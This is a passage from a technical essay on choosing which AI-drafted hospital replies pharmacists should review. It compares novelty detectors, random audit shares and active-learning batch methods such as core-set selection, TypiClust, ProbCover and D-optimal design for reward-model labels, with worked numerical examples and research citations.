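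B × (q − π) × (e_N − e_F).

For the imperfect detector, this is 100 × (0.246 − 0.02) × (0.20 − 0.03), or about 3.8. If novel drafts are wrong less often than familiar ones, the last factor is negative, so a better detector makes the selection worse.

When errors differ in seriousness, the comparison should use average harm per draft. Suppose a typical novel error does 1 unit of harm and a typical familiar error does 10, perhaps because the familiar ones concern doses. A novel draft then averages 0.2 units of harm and a familiar one 0.3. Using the perfect detector, the pharmacist would find six times as many errors as with random selection, but they would account for only 20 units of harm, compared with about 30. If novel drafts also take longer to check, the hospital should compare harm found per hour.

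### What fills the list

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) counts it as a false positive when a detector flags an unfamiliar input that the model handles correctly. At the hospital, false positives might include a correct reply in Welsh, a dosing schedule laid out as a table, or a rhyme to help a child remember an inhaler. Garbled text also scores high and may well be an error, but a simple automatic check could find it without a pharmacist.

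Perplexity filters give some idea of how common such false alarms are. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used one in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* to detect the gibberish that some automated attacks add to prompts. It caught nearly all of the attacks, but across five language models it also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked text in short stretches. At 9%, a filter would flag about 880 of the hospital's 9,800 familiar drafts. The rate for drafts could be quite different, though, because the instructions in the study were written by people.

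Some kinds of text are especially likely to cause false alarms. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text in Indian languages, used a separate perplexity limit for each language. The researchers still had to raise some limits after their filter flagged good text.

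Even classifiers that look for harm instead of novelty can wrongly flag creative requests. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that groups conversations by topic. The tool revealed that safety classifiers had flagged groups of harmless conversations about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

Astronomers have tried something close to the hospital's review list. Malanchev, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly detection in the Zwicky Transient Facility DR3*, used four algorithms to search 2.25 million objects in a sky survey for unusual changes in brightness. An expert examined the 277 outliers they selected. These were the results:

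| Verdict | Objects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact, such as a satellite track or camera fault | 188 | 68% |
| Real object that was already known | 66 | 24% |
| Real object not in any catalogue | 23 | 8% |

Finding 23 uncatalogued objects in 277 reviews may be an excellent result for astronomers who want discoveries. The hospital would be less satisfied if two-thirds of the cases on its list were unusual but harmless, as satellite tracks are in astronomy.

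Changing the detector may only change which unusual outputs experts review. *Effectively using unsupervised machine learning in next generation astronomical surveys* (2019) compared the top 500 anomalies from different methods and found that two lists shared only about 20 objects on average.

### Reviewer fatigue

A long run of harmless drafts could also make the pharmacists less careful. The best evidence comes from computer security, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million alerts over four years at a research computing centre with a security team of nine. The team's monitoring tool produced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. They classified 49% as benign triggers, where the alert correctly matched its rule but the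 activity had a legitimate explanation.

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21, who attributed most false alarms to benign triggers. In a hospital, a correct draft about a new drug would be a benign trigger. The detector is right that the draft is novel, so a more accurate detector would still raise this kind of false alarm.

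Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the severity scores their tools assign. The survey's evidence that judgement itself gets worse comes mainly from analysts' own impressions, so it doesn't give the hospital a number for its calculations.

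The comparison with security has limits. Most security alerts come from fixed rules, and there are far more than anyone could read, whereas the pharmacist reads 100 drafts however many the detector flags. Random review could also be more tedious, because she would find one error in every 30 drafts, compared with about one in every 14 using the imperfect detector. Fatigue is a stronger argument against choosing drafts by novelty when novel drafts are rarely wrong.

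### How a missed error becomes familiar

Adding only approved drafts to the reference set keeps known errors from looking familiar, but it doesn't help if the pharmacist approves an incorrect draft.

Suppose the maximum dose of a new drug is 20 mg, the policy writes 40 mg, and the pharmacist doesn't notice. If the score is the distance to the nearest reviewed draft, the next 50 drafts with the same mistake will get low scores, and she probably won't see any of them. If the hospital also uses her verdict as preference data, the reward model will learn to favour the wrong dose.

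Expert feedback can lower the ranking of a whole class at once. *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026) describes a system that retrains its anomaly detector on astronomers' opinions. The astronomers had consistently marked eclipsing binaries (pairs of stars that periodically block each other's light) as ordinary, and after retraining, most of these dropped out of the top-ranked candidates. This was intended, but the same process would also hide a class that the experts had misjudged. The astronomers also disagreed about what counts as an anomaly, so what drops out depends partly on who gives the feedback.

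People rarely reconsider such decisions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examined nine years of changes to a public collection of security detection rules. When a rule causes too many false alarms, a maintainer can add an exclusion that stops it from raising an alert in certain circumstances. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% remained in force after three years, and exclusions lasted about as long even when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack. The researchers point out that nobody is responsible for removing exclusions, although adding them is part of someone's job when false alarms appear.

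Many of those exclusions may be sensible, so the study doesn't show how often they hide attacks. But exclusions could build up faster in the hospital's loop, because every approved draft acts as a small exclusion that nobody deliberately wrote.

One protection is to count a kind of draft as familiar only after several pharmacists have approved examples of it. If each pharmacist independently misses a particular error 10% of the time, the chance that three pharmacists all miss it is 0.1%. The chance is much higher if they use the same outdated reference book. Approvals could also expire after six months, or whenever a drug's official leaflet changes.

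### Adding estimates of error and harm

The hospital could use novelty as one input to a score that also estimates how likely a draft is to be wrong. Ren and colleagues tried a simple version, adding novelty and perplexity ranks. A better estimate may come from past verdicts. Gulati and Wunder trained a probe to predict wrong answers from a language model's internal activity as it judged its own solutions to mathematics problems. They compared the probe with the probability the model gave to the verdict "yes", for three models on two datasets. When reviewers could check 5% of answers, the probe caught more of the errors in all six cases, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points.

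In one of those cases, the two methods did not clearly differ in AUROC, but the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends on the share of errors caught, averaged over every possible budget.

The probe's AUROC fell whenever the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, although they also changed some of the models' settings between datasets. This supports continuing to use novelty to select some drafts, because an error estimate may be least reliable on drafts unlike those it learned from. But reviewing novel drafts leaves fewer reviews for drafts the probe rates as likely to be wrong. If a probe could pick out 500 familiar drafts of which 15% were wrong, 100 reviews of those drafts would find about 15 errors, twice as many as 100 reviews of drafts flagged by the imperfect detector.

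Another option is to train a classifier to recognise harmless oddities. Semenikhin, Kornilov and colleagues (2024), in *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection*, trained one on 3,311 objects that astronomers had labelled as artefacts or real. They gave its output to an anomaly detector that also adjusted after each expert verdict. In three runs of 100 reviews, the number of artefacts fell from 27 to 3 in one and from 59 to 21 in another, but rose from 12 to 15 in the third, which had few to begin with. The classifier tended to score objects unlike its training examples near 0.5, which makes it less likely to reject a real discovery.

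If a similar classifier removed 80% of the familiar drafts from the hospital's 650 flags and kept 90% of the novel ones, 242 drafts would remain. About 13% of them would be wrong, instead of 7%.

Estimating harm is harder. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by

probability of error × ease of correction × impact / cost of review.

They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, ranking by risk alone and by the full formula both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, the lowest share possible. But the full formula selected more errors that reviewers could correct from the available evidence. After review, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained uncorrected with the risk ranking, compared with 71.6% with the full formula.

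However, the formula left more harm unreviewed when the researchers weighted errors by their impact. It favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, and in one detailed run it sent reviewers none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. That would serve the hospital poorly, because a pharmacist can stop a dangerous draft even if she can't easily rewrite it. The hospital should probably leave ease of correction out of the formula when the aim is to protect patients.

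### Groups and quotas

Grouping similar drafts saves the pharmacist from reading 40 versions of the same harmless oddity. Data analysts interviewed for *PIXAL* (2022) said that grouping similar anomalies helped them work out the causes but took a long time by hand. A program can group anomalies in an embedding space and use people's feedback on a few members to score the whole group. *Improve black-box sequential anomaly detector relevancy with limited user feedback* (2020) reports that this significantly improved precision and recall for a range of detectors.

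One draft is often too few to judge a group. If 4 of 20 similar drafts are wrong, reading one gives a 20% chance of finding an error, and reading three raises that to only 51%. Drafts that give different doses may have almost the same embeddings, so the program should avoid treating them as duplicates.

Quotas limit how much of the list any one region of the data can fill. The hospital might allow at most 10 reviews a week for replies in Welsh and reserve 20 for replies about common drugs with dangerous side effects. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a more flexible method, which groups the data by features and by the model's confidence, then balances exploring new groups against returning to those where an expert has found errors. This method can examine groups in which the model is confident, so it could direct reviews to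 errors that don't look unusual. Fixed limits would be easier to manage, but they could restrict reviews of Welsh replies just as the policy started to mistranslate doses.

### Reserving some reviews for random drafts

The simplest remedy is to choose some of the drafts at random. Suppose the pharmacist reads 70 flagged drafts and 30 random ones from the rest. These are the expected numbers of errors she would find:

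| Detector and error rate of novel drafts | 100 flagged | 70 flagged, 30 random | 100 random from all drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, 20% | 20.0 | 14.9 | 3.3 |
| Imperfect, 20% | 7.2 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Imperfect, 2% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Perfect, 2% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

With the split, the pharmacist catches about 5 fewer errors a week in the best case for novelty and only about 1 fewer with the more realistic detector. In return, the pharmacist finds nearly one error a week among drafts that the detector scores as familiar.

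The random share also gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate. With the imperfect detector, she reads 70 of the 650 flagged drafts, chosen at random, and 30 of the 9,350 others. Each error among the 70 counts as about 9.3 errors, and each among the 30 as about 312. The total divided by 10,000 is the estimated rate. One week's estimate is very rough, because each error among the 30 adds 3.1 percentage points, and in about 39% of weeks the 30 will contain no errors. The average estimate over 12 similar weeks should be within about 1.7 points of the true 3.3%, with 95% confidence.

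Tax authorities face the same choice between finding errors and measuring them. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the US Internal Revenue Service, which audits some returns because they look suspicious and others at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Using past random audits from 2006 to 2014, the researchers simulated several ways to choose 600 returns a year:

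| Selection method | Extra tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest, some random | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

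The estimate in the second row uses only the random audits. It is unbiased in theory, but it varies widely because the sample is small. Adaptive bin sampling, the researchers' own method, sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment and samples the higher groups more heavily. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the estimate can use all the audits. Setting a minimum chance for each group reduces the estimate's variation further.

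These audits targeted predicted underpayment, which is closer to an error estimate than to a novelty score. Still, the results suggest that the hospital could get a much less biased measure of its error rate by giving up a small part of its yield.

Random reviews take longer to find rare faults than common ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether people still understand research done by AI, suggests choosing some audits by importance or novelty and others at random. If 25% of audits would reveal a failure, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. The outdated dose limit affects about 1.5% of the familiar drafts, so a 99% chance of finding it takes about 305 random reviews, or about ten weeks at 30 a week.

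Comparing the error rates in the two shares also shows whether flagging novel drafts finds more errors than choosing at random. After 12 weeks with the imperfect detector, the pharmacist would expect to find about 60 errors in 840 flagged drafts (7%) and 11 in 360 random ones (3%). The difference between these rates is about three times its standard error, so chance probably wouldn't explain it. If the flagged drafts were wrong no more often than the random ones, the hospital could give most of their places to drafts with a high estimated risk of serious harm.

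## Choosing a batch for coverage or for representativeness

When pharmacists label drafts to improve the reward model, a near-duplicate of a draft they have just labelled usually adds little. A program that chooses the drafts therefore has to compare them with one another as well as with the reference set.

### Why the highest scores are often near-duplicates

Suppose the hospital starts prescribing a new inhaler, and the policy writes 250 drafts about it in a week. Each is at a distance of about 10 from the nearest reviewed draft. Another 50 drafts are about new eye drops, at a distance of about 9. Ranking by distance fills all 200 review places with inhaler drafts. The reference set changes only after the pharmacists record their verdicts, so the 200th inhaler draft scores as high as the first.

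Ranking by uncertainty has the same problem, since a reward model that has high uncertainty on one inhaler draft probably has high uncertainty on the rest. Active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies which examples people should label, traditionally avoided this by choosing one example, getting its label and retraining the model before choosing the next. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that this is impractical for deep networks, because one label hardly changes the network and every retraining takes a long time. Deep networks therefore need labels in large batches, but a large batch of high-scoring examples tends to contain many similar ones.

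Better scores don't solve the problem. Sener and Savarese also tried an "oracle" that favoured the images with the highest true loss, which can't be calculated without labels. Choosing images at random still worked better.

### Coverage

One solution is to choose a batch that leaves no draft far from a chosen one. The k-center problem makes this precise. It asks for the k items that minimise the largest distance from any item to its nearest chosen item:

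min over batches S of max over items x of min over s in S of d(x, s).

Finding the best batch is computationally intractable in general, but a simple "farthest-first" algorithm comes close:

1. Start with the items that already have labels, or with any one item if there are none.
2. For every remaining item, find the distance to the nearest labelled or chosen item.
3. Add the item with the largest such distance to the batch.
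4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full.

This is the nearest-neighbour novelty score, except that a draft counts as familiar as soon as the program chooses it, before anyone has read it. In the example, the program would choose one draft about inhalers and then one about eye drops.

With this algorithm, the largest distance from any item to its nearest pick is at most twice the smallest that any batch of the same size could achieve. Suppose that after k picks, the farthest remaining item is r from its nearest pick. That item and the k picks are all at least r apart, because each pick was the farthest item at the time. For any batch of k items, two of these k + 1 items must share the same nearest batch item, and at least one of the two must be r/2 or more away from it. No batch of k items can therefore reduce the largest distance below r/2.

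### Representativeness

A representative batch contains items typical of the dense regions of the data. The k-medoids method chooses the k items that minimise the total distance from all items to their nearest chosen one, so 1,000 similar drafts have much more influence on the choice than a single odd one. Other methods estimate density directly and choose items with many close neighbours.

Suppose there are ten drafts at 0, ten at 2 and one at 10, and the pharmacists can label two:

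| Drafts chosen | Largest distance | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 0 and 2 | 8 | 8 |

Coverage picks the outlier and one draft from either cluster, while representativeness picks one draft from each cluster. Coverage wastes one of its two picks if the outlier is garbled text, but representativeness misses the outlier even if it is the first draft about a new drug. With three picks, both methods would choose 0, 2 and 10, so they disagree here only because there are fewer picks than groups.

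### Core-set selection and BADGE

Sener and Savarese used the k-center problem to find a core-set, a small set of examples from which a model learns almost as much as it would from the whole pool. They proved a bound on the gap between the model's average loss on the whole pool and on the labelled examples. The gap is at most a constant times the largest distance from any example in the pool to its nearest labelled example, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. A new label improves this bound only if it reduces that largest distance.

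The proof assumes that the model fits its labelled examples perfectly, and that losses and label probabilities change smoothly with distance. Doses violate the smoothness assumption, since "3 mg" and "8 mg" drafts can be very close together but need opposite labels. The bound gives a single garbled draft far from everything else as much influence as thousands of ordinary ones.

In tests on three image datasets, core-set selection produced more accurate models than every method the researchers compared it with, including random choice. The gains were largest when the model also learned from unlabelled images. Choosing cluster centres worked poorly, perhaps because the random images labelled at the start already covered the centres and the method then missed the tails.

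Computing distances took 104 seconds, and the greedy algorithm then took 2 seconds to choose 5,000 images. A more exact search took another 244 seconds and improved accuracy slightly. That search can also leave up to 0.01% of the items uncovered to limit the influence of outliers. At the hospital, that would be up to two of the 20,000 drafts.

Coverage takes no account of whether the model already handles an item well. BADGE, the method in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019), combines diversity with uncertainty. As *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) explains, BADGE treats the model's predicted class as correct and computes the gradient that training on it would produce in the last layer. If h is the item's embedding and pᵢ is the probability of class i, the gradient has one block for each class:

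- (pᵢ − 1)h for the predicted class
- pᵢh for every other class.

With two classes, a prediction made with 99% confidence gives blocks of −0.01h and 0.01h, while one made with 50% confidence gives −0.5h and 0.5h, which are 50 times as long. BADGE then picks items at random, favouring those whose gradients are far from those of items already chosen. Confident predictions all have gradients near zero, so BADGE seldom picks many of them. It also tends to avoid picking several similar uncertain items. BADGE performed as well as or better than other active learning methods across different networks and batch sizes.

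### Typical examples for small budgets

When labels are very scarce, typical examples can be more useful than unusual ones. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain this with a model that learns an easy region and a hard region separately. In their example, the easy region contains 80% of the data and its error after m₁ labels is exp(−m₁). The hard region contains 20%, and its error after m₂ labels is exp(−0.1m₂). The overall error is therefore

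0.8 exp(−m₁) + 0.2 exp(−0.1m₂).

At the start, a label in the easy region reduces the overall error at a rate of 0.8, compared with 0.02 in the hard region. After eight easy labels and two hard ones, the rates are about 0.0003 and 0.016, so the hard region is the better choice. With random labelling, the switch comes after about five labels. Real tasks need far more labels, but the same reversal can occur. If the easy region contained less than about 9% of the data in this example, it would be better to start with the hard region.

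Their method, TypiClust, divides the data into clusters and picks the most typical item from each of the largest clusters that have no labels yet. An item's typicality is

1 / (average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours).

TypiClust therefore prefers the items that a nearest-neighbour novelty score, measured against the same pool, would rank lowest.

With ten labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a model that also learned from unlabelled photographs reached 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection. In the small-budget tests, the established methods, including core-set selection and BADGE, generally did no better than random selection. Choosing the most typical images without clustering produced near-duplicates and poor accuracy.

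Bad uncertainty estimates from a model trained on only a few labels aren't the whole explanation. Hacohen and colleagues used a second network, trained on all the labels, to find the uncertain images, and labelling those images still gave poor results.

At large budgets, the preference reversed in favor of atypical items. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) tested an inverted TypiClust that picks the most atypical item in each cluster. This version beat random choice at large budgets but wasn't competitive with the best methods. The result modestly supports using novelty to choose what to label once a model has plenty of labels.

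### ProbCover and the choice of radius

*Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel et al., 2022) explains the reversal geometrically. Core-set selection covers every item with the smallest possible radius. The paper's method, ProbCover, fixes the radius and covers as many items as possible. Despite its name, ProbCover favours representativeness, because it can leave outliers uncovered.

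The reasoning uses a classifier that gives each item the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Its error rate is at most

(1 − share of items covered) + (1 − purity),

where purity is the share of items whose neighbours within the radius all have the same label. With few labels, covering everything requires such a large radius that purity collapses. Finding the best batch is again intractable, but a greedy algorithm is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many items as the best batch would.

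In the example with 21 drafts, ProbCover with a radius of 1 picks one draft at 0 and one at 2, which together cover 20 drafts. With a radius of 2, one pick at 0 covers both clusters, so the other pick goes to the outlier. The larger radius would be a mistake if the drafts at 0 were correct and those at 2 were wrong.

Yehuda and colleagues compared ProbCover with core-set selection on CIFAR-10:

| Labels | Result |
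|---|---|
| 100 chosen | ProbCover beat core-set selection |
| 1,000 random, then 1,000 chosen | Only ProbCover clearly beat random choice |
| 5,000 random, then 5,000 chosen | Core-set selection beat random choice, and ProbCover was the least effective |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, because the smallest test used features learned without labels and the other two used features from the classifier.

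Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, found that ProbCover is very sensitive to its radius and that the original rule for setting the radius often fails. Their method, MaxHerding, replaces the sharp cutoff with a similarity that fades gradually with distance, and they show that its objective is a form of k-medoids. MaxHerding generally performed best with few labels, but simple uncertainty methods did better when 1,000 images were labelled per round.

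They also tested datasets in which some classes were much rarer than others. Core-set selection generally beat random choice on these datasets, though not on balanced ones. Accuracy with ProbCover sometimes fell as labels were added. Patients also ask about some drugs far more often than others, so choosing purely by density could leave the hospital with no labels for the drugs they rarely ask about.

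### Outliers that a model can't learn

Coverage helps only if the model can learn from the unusual items it selects. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods, including three versions of core-set selection, on visual question answering (answering questions about pictures). Across five models and four datasets, the methods showed little or no improvement over random choice, and some did worse.

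The researchers traced the failure to collective outliers, groups of similar examples that differ from the rest of the data. Some groups contained questions that required the model to read text in the picture, and others contained questions that required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car. In one large dataset, 25% to 30% of the examples were so hard that models failed to learn them. The researchers examined 100 hard examples from each of two datasets, and all were collective outliers.

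Uncertainty methods selected these examples because the models never became confident about them. Core-set selection chose them because they differed from the labelled examples. The models didn't learn useful representations of them, so the remaining ones still looked different and the method kept choosing more. An allowance for 0.01% of items, like the one Sener and Savarese used, would hardly matter when a quarter of the pool is unlearnable.

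Removing half of the pool, mostly collective outliers, made active learning two to three times as label-efficient as random choice. Removing 25% or 10% helped less. But the researchers identified the outliers by training on the whole labelled pool, so this was a diagnostic test that a team with unlabelled data could not use.

At the hospital, collective outliers might be replies to patients who attached a photograph of a rash. If the reward model receives only text, it can't learn whether those replies fit the photographs, however many labels it is trained on. The pharmacists might still need to read the replies to protect patients, but their verdicts probably won't improve the reward model much.

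### Information in preference pairs

For preference pairs, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, score a batch by its Fisher information, which measures how precisely the labels would determine the weights of the reward model's last layer:

I = Σ p(1 − p)(e_A − e_B)(e_A − e_B)ᵀ.

Here p is the reward model's current probability that draft A wins. This is similar to the matrix H used to estimate uncertainty from preference pairs, but it includes the weights favouring close contests, which *RewardUQ* omits.

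The score for the whole batch is the determinant of I, which penalises duplicates. Statisticians call this approach D-optimal design. Suppose pairs 1 and 2 each have an embedding difference of (1, 0), pair 3 has (0, 1), and p is 0.5 for all three. Choosing pairs 1 and 2 gives a determinant of 0, because neither pair contains information about the second weight. Choosing pairs 1 and 3 gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

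Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, including uncertainty alone, diversity alone and a core-set method. They used three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. In each round, they used a rule to choose 125 to 1,000 pairs of responses from 20,000 candidates, and an existing reward model labeled them instead of people. D-optimal design and a version that also counted earlier labels gave the best and most stable results. Both improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts usually helped every rule, especially uncertainty alone.

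This is the most direct evidence on how to choose what to label for a reward model. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also presents Fisher information as a principled alternative to choosing the pairs the reward model is least confident about. But simulated labels leave out some difficulties of human labels, such as disagreement between pharmacists. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs informative embeddings, as the last-layer bound does.

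Their computational shortcut also weakens the protection against duplicates. It scores each pair by its effect on the determinant of the whole candidate pool, then takes the highest-scoring pairs. Suppose the pool has ten pairs like pair 1, which score 0.1 each, and two like pair 3, which score 0.5 each. A batch of two would then contain both pairs like pair 3 and have a determinant of 0. We therefore can't conclude that the good results came from choosing the batch as a whole.

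The hospital could avoid this by adding one pair at a time and updating the matrix after each. At every step it would take the pair with the largest

p(1 − p) × (e_A − e_B)ᵀI⁻¹(e_A − e_B),

where I includes the pairs already labelled or chosen, plus a small constant that ensures it has an inverse. Like farthest-first selection, this lowers the scores of similar pairs as soon as the program chooses one of them.

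### Labels for finding the best draft

An earlier experiment at Google DeepMind showed that the most informative comparison isn't always the most useful one. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had a small language model write 100 responses to each prompt. A selection method chose two of them for comparison, and a reward model based on a larger language model stood in for the human rater. The experiment trained a separate reward model on these comparisons, 32 at a time.

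The best method, double Thompson sampling, draws one plausible set of rewards and picks the response with the highest reward, then repeats this with a new draw to pick the second response. It needed far fewer comparisons to reach high performance than choosing pairs at random from the model's output. It also beat infomax, which chooses the pair whose outcome is most uncertain across plausible reward models.

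Suppose draft A has a reward of 0.8, draft B's is between 0.4 and 1.0, and draft C's is between −1.0 and 0.5. The chance that A beats B is then between 45% and 60%, and the chance that A beats C is between 57% and 86%. Infomax would compare A with C because the range for C is wider, even though C can't be the best draft. Double Thompson sampling would compare A with B.

If the hospital uses its reward model only to pick the best of several drafts, it should follow double Thompson sampling and concentrate on the leading candidates. If it also uses the model to hold back dangerous drafts, it needs accurate rewards for bad drafts too, so comparisons involving C may be worthwhile.

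### Matching the method to the budget and the outliers

These results support different choices for different situations:

| Situation | Suitable choice |
|---|---|
| Few labels, and more groups of drafts than reviews | Representative drafts from different clusters |
| Many labels, and rare groups that the model can learn | Coverage, or a mix of diversity and uncertainty |
| Large groups that the model can't learn | Random or representative drafts, with a limit on those groups |
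| Preference pairs with informative embeddings | D-optimal design, updated after each pick |
| Catching errors before they reach patients | Drafts with a high estimated risk, plus a random share |

Hacohen and colleagues note that the number of labels at which a small budget becomes a large one depends on the task. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers that learn a fixed list of classes. A reward model already trained on millions of general preference pairs may be good at judging whether a reply is clear but have learned almost nothing about inhalers. The hospital's label budget could then be large for judging style but small for judging doses. There is also no clear threshold at which the outlier rate becomes too high, although a quarter of the pool was evidently too much for the methods that Karamcheti and colleagues tested.

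The hospital can compare the methods on preference pairs it has already labelled, without taking more of the pharmacists' time. It would set aside 1,000 random pairs for testing and hide the labels on the rest. Each method would then choose 500 of those, and the hospital would train a reward model on each set. An accuracy of 75% on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the hospital should repeat the comparison with different random splits and ignore small differences. Old pairs may contain fewer oddities than this week's drafts, so a pharmacist should also look through some of the new drafts that the winning method selects. If most are garbled or depend on photographs, the hospital should filter out such drafts before using a week's reviews to label them.
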